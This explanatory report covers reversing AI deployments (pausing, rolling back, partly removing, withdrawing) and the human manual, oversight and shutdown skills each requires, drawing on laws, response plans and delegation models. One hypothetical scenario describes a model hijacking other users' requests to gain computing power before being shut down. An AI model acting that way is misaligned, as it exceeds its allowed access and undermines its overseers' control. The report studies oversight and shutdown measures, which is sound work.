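# Pausing, rolling back, partly removing or fully withdrawing AI, and the human skills each option needs

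## The four options and the human skills in question

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means handing a task or decision to an AI system, and the degree of delegation is the share of the work the system does. Hospitals delegate part of the reading of scans, and software firms delegate much of the writing of code. People can also take the work back. In *AI Debris*, a paper about what remains in an organisation after an AI system is gone, Frimpong (2026) observes that organisations pause, replace or quietly drop many systems after poor performance, a lawsuit or a political backlash.

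The four ways to reverse the use of AI are to pause new AI, roll back to an older model, remove AI from selected functions, or withdraw it altogether. Each requires someone to do or watch something that the AI was handling, and works only if that person still can. Whether a small reversal requires less of people than a complete one is an open question. Few studies test this directly, and most of the relevant evidence comes from related fields such as aviation and medicine.

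### What each option stops and what it leaves running

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital AI tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding), highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. Radiologists or emergency clinicians look at the flags and the images and decide on treatment. A senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the slow loss of accuracy that can occur after a tool goes into use. For this example, we also assume that the hospital uses AI to sort routine chest X-rays and book appointments.

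A pause stops new AI deployments, or the training that leads to them, while existing systems keep running. If the hospital pauses, it cancels its order for a tool that reads mammograms, but its haemorrhage tool keeps flagging bleeds and nobody's work changes. The developer, the company that builds the model, can also pause by not training the next version. The deployer, here the hospital that uses the model in its own service, might not notice a developer's pause for a year.

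A rollback replaces the model in use with an earlier or less capable one. The hospital finds that the newest version misses a certain type of bleed and goes back to last year's. AI still reads every head scan but makes different mistakes. The old version may miss small bleeds that the new one caught, in which case radiologists who relied on the tool to find them must look for them again.

Selective removal takes AI out of chosen high-stakes functions while it stays in use elsewhere. In a hospital, for example, radiologists might read emergency head scans without AI, while software still sorts chest X-rays and books appointments. Full withdrawal ends the use of AI in every function of an organisation, a sector or a society. The two options are much the same for a radiologist reading emergency head scans, who has no AI score to consult in either case, but under full withdrawal the rest of the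 hospital's staff, including those who book appointments, also work without AI.

The pause, the rollback and selective removal are partial reversals. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides the range more finely, listing measures for developers that run from limits on single users to full shutdown. The options also overlap a little. If the hospital rolls back to a model so weak that the staff ignore it, the hospital has in effect removed AI from the function.

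### Manual, oversight and shutdown competence

Manual competence is the ability to do a task to an acceptable standard without AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) quantifies this ability in an economic model as the fraction of a standard task load that a worker completes correctly, unaided, in a given period. The paper describes the worker as the fallback, meaning the person or system that takes over when the AI fails, meets a case outside its domain, or is unavailable.

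Oversight competence is the ability to judge AI output, notice when it is wrong and correct it. Gaube and colleagues likewise define human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and add that an overseer can intervene only if they can recognise that something needs doing and have the control to do it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, however, reserve the word "control" for operational measures before or during use, and "oversight" for review after the fact or at the level of policy. Oversight competence as used here covers some of both. They agree with Gaube and colleagues that an overseer must be able to detect failures, and call this ability the fundamental requirement of oversight.

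Shutdown competence is the ability to decide on a stop, carry it out completely and foresee what depends on the stopped system. The last part is easy to underrate. In the hospital, the haemorrhage score might also set the order in which scans reach the radiologist's screen. If somebody switches the tool off, the queue goes back to order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed could wait behind six people with headaches. For similar reasons, Frimpong objects to treating withdrawal as a purely technical step. Workflows keep the shape the AI gave them, its scores stay in the records, and removing the system does not restore the human capacity it displaced.

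That claim about human capacity is plausible, but Frimpong's two cases do not establish it. One is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong concedes that there is no independently verified account of how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk-scoring algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against about 26,000 families. The records of its aftermath are extensive, but they concern debt, compensation and public trust, and barely cover whether officials had lost the ability to judge a benefits claim.

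Different people have these skills. Front-line workers have the manual skills, and the deployer decides how many of them to employ and whether they get any practice. The developer's engineers may understand the model very well, but they generally cannot read a head scan.

Oversight is spread across more roles. Gaube and colleagues divide it into layers: a radiologist corrects a report on one patient, a system designer watches for drift across many patients and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper about AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, argues that oversight currently falls almost entirely on users and should be shared with developers and deployers.

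Shutdown competence can be divided further. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) breaks control into sensing, deciding and intervening. In the hospital, different people could do each of these. The safety officer could notice the drift, a state regulator or the hospital's management could decide to stop the tool, and the vendor or the IT department could turn it off. The person who knows what work depended on the tool may be a ward clerk whom none of them thought to ask.

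### The competence bar

The competence bar for an option is how skilled people must be, how many of them there must be, and how soon they must be ready. An option can lower one of these requirements without changing another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital takes 300 scans a day, 30 of them emergency head scans, and that one radiologist can read 30 a day unaided. Removing AI from emergency head scans then requires one unaided reader a day, while full withdrawal requires ten. Selective removal therefore needs a tenth as many readers, but the one reader must be as skilled as each of the ten. It also doesn't allow a longer readiness time, because emergency scans cannot wait until next week, whereas some routine X-rays could.

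Sometimes the only difficulty is a shortage of staff. Chin and colleagues describe Klarna, a financial technology company that reported in 2024 that AI assistants handled two thirds of its customer-service chats. It shrank its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and resumed hiring. Klarna had too few staff, but nothing in their account suggests that those who remained had forgotten how to answer customers.

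Extra people do not make up for missing skill, though. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who overlook a mistake because they are merely fallible from those who lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure. A further review helps in the first case, but in the second, another reviewer with the same gap in understanding will miss the same error in a scan.

### Bainbridge's argument

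The best-known reason to doubt that people keep these skills after delegating the work comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge considered industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator stays on for abnormal conditions. The operator has to monitor the computer and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge argued that both duties require practice that operators no longer get when the computer runs the process.

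She starts with taking over. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skill deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may now be an inexperienced one. He then has trouble telling whether an odd reading means a fault in the plant or his own clumsy move. He also takes over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary shift.

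Operators also get worse at diagnosing faults. To work out what has failed, and whether to shut down or recover, they need to know how the process behaves. People acquire such knowledge by using it and recall it well only if they use it often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

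Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before they took over. This preparation is the readiness part of the bar, and without it a competent person can still fail at a sudden handover.

Bainbridge thought that watching takes no less skill than doing. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A monitor also has to know what correct behaviour looks like. If the owners installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the monitor cannot check its decisions one by one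 and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is doing the job.

Her remedy was to have operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

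The paper reports no experiment of its own and draws on other people's studies, mostly from the 1970s and early 1980s. The manual skill it discusses is largely a matter of timing and touch, whereas reading a scan depends more on perception and knowledge. Its argument about diagnosis therefore applies better to the hospital than its argument about manual skill. Later writers have extended the argument anyway. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates its core, that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply it to AI agents and warn that people may lose the ability to perform tasks "or judge them accurately". They also worry about juniors, who build expertise by doing the routine work that AI takes over first.

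*Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a paper on insurance and preserved human skill, credits Lovett (2026) with the point that effective oversight depends on the expertise that adopting AI undermines. The paper also distinguishes experts who lose a skill from novices who never acquire it. Skill loss among experts has been measured in at least one case. Singh and colleagues cite endoscopists whose unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after routine work with AI.

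How far oversight depends on manual skill is less settled than repeated claims suggest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer can be an expert in the subject or an "oversight expert" trained in how AI fails. It takes from earlier work four requirements for an effective overseer, none of which is the ability to do the task unaided: causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (the ability to know what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions.

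In the hospital, the skills needed probably depend on the layer of oversight. A safety officer who can't read a scan can still see from the statistics that the tool has started flagging half as many bleeds as last year. But someone who has to decide tonight whether the tool missed a bleed in a particular patient more or less has to be able to find the bleed themselves.

### Two expectations

A smaller reversal gives fewer people new tasks, almost by definition, but it may not require less skill from each of them. A pause gives nobody a new task, selective removal gives new tasks to one department, and full withdrawal gives them to everyone. Yet even if only one person has to read emergency scans without AI, that person still needs to be highly skilled.

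During a pause, the existing AI keeps running and staff keep watching it, so if Bainbridge is right, their manual skills continue to fade. A three-year pause demands little of a hospital's radiologists, but may leave them less able to manage a larger reversal afterwards.

The opposing expectation is that a mixed arrangement, in which AI handles some of the work and people handle the rest unaided, needs both manual and oversight skills. After full withdrawal there is no new AI output to judge, but after selective removal the hospital needs people who can read a head scan alone and people who can catch the software's mistakes on a chest X-ray. On a small night shift, one person may need to do both.

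Bainbridge cites two older studies that suggest mixing manual and automated work may have drawbacks. In Ephrath (1980), performance was worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that manual control worked better with a single control loop, while an autopilot worked better in a complex cockpit simulator. They also observed that people take time to shift from monitoring to controlling. Neither study removed automation from one task while keeping it in another, so both apply to selective removal only by analogy.

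However, a mixed arrangement could maintain the skill it requires, because unaided work on head scans is practice, much like Bainbridge's hands-on period in each shift.

Both expectations can be true at once. A department might need fewer people after selective removal than after full withdrawal, but need each of them to be good at more things. The contents of the table below follow from the definitions alone, but evidence is needed to determine the level of skill each cell requires.

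| Option | Manual competence | Oversight competence | Shutdown competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No new demand | Same demand as before, for every system still running | Decide on the halt and enforce it; no running system stops |
| Rollback | No new demand, except for work the older model cannot do | Needed for a model with different abilities and errors | Replace the model wherever it runs; foresee what relied on the newer one |
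| Selective removal | Needed in the chosen functions | Needed in the functions that keep AI | Stop AI in the chosen functions; foresee effects on the rest |
| Full withdrawal | Needed in every function that AI served | No new AI output left to judge | Stop every system; foresee everything that depends on any of them |

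## What laws and response plans require people to be able to do

Laws and response plans can help show what level of skill each option needs, because they set out in advance who does what when an AI system goes wrong. Those discussed here cover in detail how to monitor and stop a system, but contain much less about the people who do the work afterwards.

### A response plan for developers

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien and colleagues drew up an early, detailed list of partial options. They noted that there was very little public work at the time on what a developer should do if a released model turns out to be dangerous. Their plan is for models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls, and it is largely unenforceable for open models, whose files anyone can download and run.

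The measures fall into five classes, which a developer can combine. The last column shows which of the four options each class most resembles from a customer's point of view.

| Class of restriction | Examples | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block a person or group; keep access only for an approved list | Removal, for those who lose access |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour or the number of users | None; the same model does less work |
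| Capabilities | Shorten the text the model can take in; filter its output; limit its autonomy | Rollback, in effect, to a weaker model |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications; offer only a narrower version | Selective removal |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market; cut the power; destroy it; bar its return until an independent review | Removal from every function that used this model |

Even shutdown falls short of full withdrawal, since a customer who loses one model may still have others.

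Rollback is one of the fallbacks that developers and customers should agree on before anything goes wrong, rather than a separate class. A safety-critical customer might stay on the approved list, return to a previous model, or switch to software without AI "or even human operators". Only the switch to human operators clearly requires people who can do the whole task manually.

Selective removal takes AI out of high-stakes functions first, whereas the approved list takes it out of them last. In two of the plan's hypothetical emergencies, the developer restricts ordinary users and lets essential ones, such as emergency services, keep the model for longer. O'Brien and colleagues define high-stakes applications as those where the model's failure or removal could cause significant harm, so there is a case for both approaches. The choice depends partly on how much time there is. A hospital with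 a year to prepare can let its radiologists practise before it takes AI out of emergency head scans. If the developer has only an hour to act, leaving the haemorrhage tool on may be safer than handing the scans to radiologists who aren't ready.

The plan divides the response to an incident into four stages:

- **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, and writes a plan that assigns roles and authority. It trains staff to follow the plan.
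- **Monitoring and analysis.** Analysts sort real incidents from false alarms and pass the serious ones up.
- **Execution.** The developer contains the problem, tries to remove its cause and helps customers switch to a fallback.
- **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer repairs and tests the model, ideally with outside help, and decides whether to release it again.

At these stages, the developer's staff must be able to oversee the AI and shut it down. Part of the difficulty is deciding who may order a stop. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota as one way of sharing that authority, since any worker on its production line could stop the line by pulling a cord.

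In one of their scenarios, between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the analysts have concluded that there was a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further authorisation. Later tests show that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power. The company will not bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

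The refusal matters for rollback because an earlier version may share the fault. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues include removing previous versions in a shutdown when it is unclear whether going back would help. Someone at the developer must be able to test the old model for the fault, and customers have nothing to roll back to until that testing is done. In the meantime, a hospital that had planned on a rollback would need radiologists who can read head scans without AI. A rollback can therefore require, at short notice, the same level of skill as selective removal.

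The plan has little about those radiologists. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require customers to have fallbacks, but they concede that customers may neglect this or build inadequate ones. They leave open which customers a shutdown would hurt most. Past shutdowns offer little guidance because Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before many customers could come to depend on them.

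### What developers have adopted

Developers have since published their own policies, which concentrate on pauses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development, if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic has replaced the version of its policy that METR counted, so the totals may have changed. Developers halted some training and releases in 2026, as a later section describes.

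METR identifies nine elements that the policies have in common, including capability thresholds, security for the model's files and a schedule of tests. The nine do not include a return to an earlier model or a fallback for customers, although an individual policy could still provide for either. The policies mostly call for skill in finding out what a model can do, and seven of the twelve include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. That work falls to the developer's engineers and does not test how a hospital's staff would manage without the model.

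### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses "withdrawal" in a narrower sense. Article 3 defines it as preventing a system in the supply chain from being sold or supplied, and "recall" as getting a system back from its deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the maker of the haemorrhage tool withdraws it in this sense, other hospitals cannot buy it, but the tool in our example keeps running, much as it would in a pause. A recall takes the tool away but leaves the hospital with its AI for chest X-rays and appointments, so for the hospital it amounts to selective removal.

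Most of the relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit assessment, critical infrastructure and some regulated products. Under Article 20, a provider (roughly, the developer) with reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Restoring an earlier version might count as a correction, but the article does not mention rollback.

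Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

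This is a fairly full description of oversight competence and of the part of shutdown competence that involves carrying out a stop. It only implies a need for manual competence. A radiologist who decides not to use the tool on a particular scan still has to read it, and one who reverses the tool's output needs grounds for a different answer. Article 14 protects the radiologist's power to make these decisions but does not require the hospital to check that she can read the scan unaided.

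*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also suspend a system if it poses a risk, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). A hospital that uses AI to read scans therefore needs someone who can recognise the risk and order the stop. Article 26 does not specify who reads the scans during the suspension, or require overseers to pass an exam.

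These high-risk duties do not apply yet because the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date in the EU AI Act's *Article 26* is now 2 August 2028. The haemorrhage tool would probably have the later date. The Act's general application date stayed the same, except for provisions with their own dates, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

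### Algorithmic trading

Some financial rules are more specific about skill. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) governs investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm uses AI. Automated trading can go wrong quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

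A firm must employ enough staff with the skills to manage its trading systems. They need technical knowledge of the systems, how to monitor and test them, the firm's trading strategies and its legal obligations. The firm has to specify these skills, keep them up to date through continuous training and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff must know enough to follow up automatic alerts, and they need the authority to challenge the people in charge of trading.

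The oversight rules require both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk controller to monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. The firm must also test its communication channels periodically so that people with the authority to act can reach each other in an emergency.

To stop trading, a firm needs what the regulation calls kill functionality, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to a market. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. At all times, compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does.

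Cancelling orders leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. The firm therefore needs a plan for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and "alternative arrangements" for managing its outstanding orders and positions. It must train staff in the plan, and review and test it every year. Making such a plan requires foreseeing what depends on the stopped system, a shutdown skill that Article 14 leaves out.

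The alternative arrangements come closest to requiring manual skill, because someone may have to sell the remaining shares without the algorithm. But the regulation doesn't require people to do this by hand, and a firm might use a back-up system. It also treats an orderly withdrawal from the market as an acceptable response to trouble. A trading firm can usually stop trading for an afternoon, which isn't an option for a hospital that has to read emergency scans. This may be why the regulation can set such detailed rules for stopping without addressing whether people could take over the algorithm's work.

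### Power, water and other physical systems

Operators of essential services often can't stop the work either. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies from Australia, Europe and elsewhere, covers such services. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, such as those at a dam or a wastewater plant.

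The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend a failsafe that returns any process using AI to "traditional automation or manual" control, and thresholds for switching back when the AI performs badly. They also recommend that operators' safety and incident plans explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

Traditional automation is an important intermediate step between AI and manual control. If a water plant replaces an AI controller with the older control program, its operators supervise a familiar machine instead of adjusting every valve themselves. They then need manual skills mainly if the older program is gone or also fails. The hospital has no such fallback unless it kept an older non-AI tool that can find bleeds.

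Under the guidance, staff should also learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Owners should list every AI component and every component that relies on one, so that they can see what a stop would affect. They should also negotiate with vendors over the conditions for disabling AI features, so that the operator has control.

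The agencies are less clear about how people should keep their manual skills. They recommend training that maintains "operational competencies alongside AI systems", but their example is about checking AI output. They also expect that involving a human in decisions will keep people trained for emergencies. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to doubt this where people only approve recommendations. The guidance is voluntary and sets no schedule or standard for manual drills.

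### How often manual competence is required

The table compares the five sets of rules and plans. "Required" means that the law imposes a duty, even if that duty does not apply yet.

| Text | Manual competence | Oversight competence | Shutdown competence | Options covered | Proof of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Human operators as a possible fallback; no skill level given | Recommended for the developer's staff | Recommended, with training and a written plan | Mainly rollback and selective removal | None required |
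| Developers' policies, as compared by METR | Not among the common elements | Testing of models | Conditions for halting | Pause | Checks on how companies follow the policy |
| EU AI Act | Implied only | Required | Required | Selective removal; a halt to further supply | No set test |
| European Commission rules on trading | Implied at most | Required | Required | Selective removal, up to all algorithmic trading | Regular skill evaluation; yearly test of the plan |
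| CISA | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Selective removal | None required |

Manual competence comes up less often than the other two. Neither binding text requires it by name, and the two texts that mention people taking over the work are both voluntary. All five texts cover some form of stopping.

Five texts are a small sample, and texts about stopping AI will naturally contain a lot about stopping. Some of the gap may also exist because other laws already require the skills. Radiologists have to qualify before they may read scans, whatever the AI Act requires, so legislators may have seen no need to repeat this. But a qualification earned before the hospital bought its AI tool doesn't show that a radiologist can still find a small bleed unaided after five years of using the tool.

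The pattern also gives limited support to the idea that partial reversals need less competence. The texts require less of people in a pause because the developers' conditions for halting apply to new models and leave existing work unchanged. For selective removal, the texts mostly specify how to take the AI out and let the deployer set the standard for the replacement work. The lack of a requirement for manual skill therefore doesn't show that the deployer needs little of it.

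### Who has to prove it

A requirement is also weak evidence that anyone meets it. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from the World Economic Forum, argues that regulation can guarantee that intervening is possible, but not that the person can still tell when to intervene. It proposes that the rules should require people to demonstrate that they can override the AI system, and that organisations should have staff regularly practise working without the system.

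The piece goes further and judges overseers by whether they can do the job without AI. That test suits the radiologist better than the safety officer, who works from statistics.

The trading rules come closest to requiring proof that staff have the necessary skills. Besides evaluating its staff, a firm must review its systems every year and write a validation report, which senior management approves and the internal audit department, if there is one, audits. But the firm itself specifies the skills and evaluates them. Its annual stress test, which includes running twice the highest message volume of the past six months, checks machines and procedures under load, so a firm could pass it even if its traders would misjudge an unfamiliar failure.

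The hospital would need a separate test to prove each kind of competence. For manual competence, it could have the radiologists read old scans without the tool's scores and compare their answers with the confirmed diagnoses. For oversight competence, it could slip wrong scores into a practice set and count how many the radiologists catch. None of the five texts prescribes either test, so a hospital could have complete plans and training records without knowing whether anyone on the night shift would find the bleed.

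## What models of delegation and workload predict

A law can require a hospital to have someone who can stop an AI tool, but that person may have lost skill after five years of using it. Mathematical models of delegation can be used to study this because they track skill and reliance on AI together over time. Neither of the two models below uses data from a real reversal, so they are useful mainly for working out what each option would do if skill grows with practice and fades without it.

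### Skill and delegation in two equations

One model uses three numbers, each between 0 and 1. Human capability, H, is how well people do a task without AI, as a share of full competence. Delegation, D, is the share of tasks they hand over to AI. AI capability, K, is how well the AI does the same task. H therefore measures manual competence, and the model has no separate measure of oversight or shutdown competence.

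The first equation gives the speed at which skill changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster when they already know something (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The constant α sets the speed of learning, and ε is a small number, 0.01 in the main settings, that lets a complete beginner start learning. The part after the minus sign represents forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with the share of tasks people delegate.

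The second equation gives the speed at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD̄]

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. They also copy their colleagues, and δ sets the strength of this social pressure. D̄ is the average delegation in the group, which equals D if everyone in the group is alike. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

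Each equation's output is an input to the other. With the model's baseline settings of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03 per time step, people at 80% of full competence learn as fast as they forget when they delegate about a quarter of their tasks. If they delegate more, their skill falls, the AI's lead over them grows, and they delegate more still.

As long as K is below 1, the equations have two stable states, one where people have full skill and delegate nothing, and one where they have no skill and delegate everything. A group's starting skill and delegation determine which state it ends up in.

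Simulations with this model also produced a threshold near K = 0.85, above which average skill collapses. This is the value of K at which the final average skill of 100 simulated people drops most steeply, when all of them start with about 80% skill and 10% delegation. Nothing in the equations changes at 0.85, because full skill without delegation remains stable until K reaches 1. The skill of a group that started with less skill or more delegation could collapse at a lower K, so 0.85 is not a general safety limit for AI systems.

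### Applying the model to the four options

A pause holds the AI's capability, K, fixed, but delegation still rises for as long as the AI outperforms people. If K is 0.9 and the staff have a skill of 0.8 and delegate 30% of their tasks, they are already above the 25% at which skill starts to fall. The AI's lead then grows because their skill declines, even though the AI has stopped improving.

Staff could use the pause to practise. In simulations at K = 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two fifths raised it to 0.53. These gains come from the practice rule, and a pause without one would not change the model's equations.

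A rollback lowers K. For delegation to start falling, the bracket in the second equation has to be negative, which requires

K < H − (δ/γ)D

A rollback therefore reduces delegation only if the older model is worse than the staff now are, by a margin that grows with how much they delegate. At the baseline settings, where γ and δ are equal, staff with skill H = 0.8 and delegation D = 0.3 would delegate less only if the older model scored below 0.5. A rollback from 0.9 to 0.7 would give them a worse tool, and they would still come to rely on it more.

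The size of that margin is doubtful. With H = 0.8 and D = 0.9, the condition requires K to be below zero, so staff would keep delegating more even to a tool with no ability. This implausible result arises because social pressure in the model doesn't depend on whether the tool works. Without social pressure, the condition becomes K < H. This weaker version is more plausible, because people have little reason to take work back from an older AI model that still does it better than they can.

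Selective removal sets D to zero in one function, and full withdrawal sets it to zero in every function. Where D is zero, people stop forgetting and start relearning from whatever skill they have left. The equation for a given person and task is the same in both cases, so the model doesn't predict that relearning will be easier after selective removal. This assumes that each function has its own H and that practice in one doesn't help with another.

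The second equation also shows why removal needs enforcement. The right-hand side is multiplied by D, so if D is exactly zero, it stays at zero. But if staff quietly send one case in a hundred to an AI that is better than they are, delegation grows again.

### How long relearning takes

The model's equations don't support the accompanying claim that skill loss is practically irreversible and that a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover from a decade of delegation.

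With D = 0, the first equation reduces to dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). Solving it gives the time needed to go from a starting skill H₀ to a target H₁:

t = ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((1 − H₁)(H₀ + ε))] / (α(1 + ε))

With ε = 0.01, a person with no skill reaches H = 0.5 after about 4.6/α time steps, or 92 steps at α = 0.05. The stated estimate was about 2,000 steps, which is 1/(αε), or 100/α. That estimate assumes that a person keeps learning at a complete beginner's very slow speed, but in this model learning speeds up as skill grows. Even at the starting speed throughout, reaching H = 0.5 would take 1,000 steps. A separate sensitivity analysis of the same model put recovery at about 78 steps, which matches the calculation behind the 92-step figure if the person starts at H = 0.01 instead of zero.

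Most people who have used AI for a few years will start with some competence. The table shows how long it would take to get back to 80% of full competence, calculated from the formula with α = 0.05.

| Skill when the AI is removed | Time steps to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 119 |
| 0.2 | 54 |
| 0.4 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 19 |

In the model, the skill of people who delegate everything falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in about 23 steps at the baseline forgetting rate. They then need about one and a half times as long to regain the skill as they took to lose it.

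The simulations use an α of 0.05 per time step, but a step has no stated length in real time. A person with no skill would take 21 months to reach the halfway point if a step is a week, nearly eight years if it is a month, and 92 years if it is a year.

When the model's forgetting rates were fitted to data from particular fields, the learning rate, α, was simply fixed at 1 per session, week or month, depending on the data. Taken literally, α = 1 per week means that an endoscopist with no skill would be halfway to full competence in under five weeks. The model therefore supports no particular recovery time, and certainly not one of centuries.

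People in the low-skill state will still remain there if they are free to choose how much they delegate, because the AI is better than they are and they get no practice. Selective removal and full withdrawal get them out of it by taking away that choice. For a time, people then do the work badly or slowly, and in a hospital this could do serious harm even if it lasts only a few months.

The equation also leaves out teachers. In it, a beginner improves by practising alone, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many experts are left. If a whole profession had lost the skill, relearning it could take much longer than the equation predicts.

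### How well the data support the model

Each forgetting rate, β, comes from a single measured decline, such as the fall in endoscopists' detection rates or in pilots' manual flying skills. The calculation assumes that skill fades exponentially and sets β so that the curve passes through that one measurement. A straight line or a sudden collapse could fit it equally well, so the data can't show whether there are two stable states or a threshold. The researchers acknowledge this and call the threshold a hypothesis.

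When the rates are converted to the same unit, endoscopists' skill fades about forty times as fast as pilots'. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the skills, and some may come from comparing a 12-week study with a decline over 20 years. Either way, a hospital couldn't use a forgetting rate from aviation to plan its own reversal.

A further check compared school mathematics scores from 15 countries with internet use. The model accounted for about 95% of the variation. But using the internet is not the same as delegating work to AI, and the scores end in 2022, before most pupils could have used a chatbot. Other changes over the same period, such as new curricula, could have produced a similar pattern. No country took the internet away, so the scores provide no evidence about relearning.

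### Two end states and the boundary between them

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a similar model without the social pressure. They write skill as θ, the share of tasks delegated as p and the AI's skill as θₐ:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Skill again grows with practice and fades with delegation, and Δ sets how strongly it fades. In the second equation, error is the squared distance from perfect skill. The person delegates more whenever the AI's error is smaller than their own, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

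Huang and Vishnoi prove that this system has two stable end states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. They also prove that a single curve separates the starting points that lead to each. For a given level of skill, the curve gives the highest share of tasks a person can delegate without eventually losing the skill. This share is higher for more skilled people, and a better AI lowers it for everyone.

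For a person exactly as skilled as the AI, the critical share is (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). With Δ = 2, the value used in the paper's plots, this share is 11% when θₐ is 0.8, 18% when it is 0.7 and 33% when it is 0.5.

Suppose a clerk with a skill of 0.6 delegates 20% of her cases to an AI with a skill of 0.8. This is more than her critical share, which is at most 11%, so she is heading towards dependence. If her employer rolls back to a model at 0.7, her critical share is still at most 18%, so the rollback doesn't save her skill. With a model at 0.5, her critical share is at least 33%, and her skill recovers.

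The timing of the rollback also matters. If the employer waits until her skill has fallen to 0.4 and she delegates half her cases, her critical share is at most 33% even with the model rolled back to 0.5, so a rollback that would have worked earlier no longer does.

In this model, an older AI can help the clerk's skill recover even if it is slightly better than she is. She may delegate a little more at first, but she still does most cases herself, and her skill can overtake the AI's. K < H is therefore the condition for delegation to fall at once, but skill can sometimes recover eventually without it.

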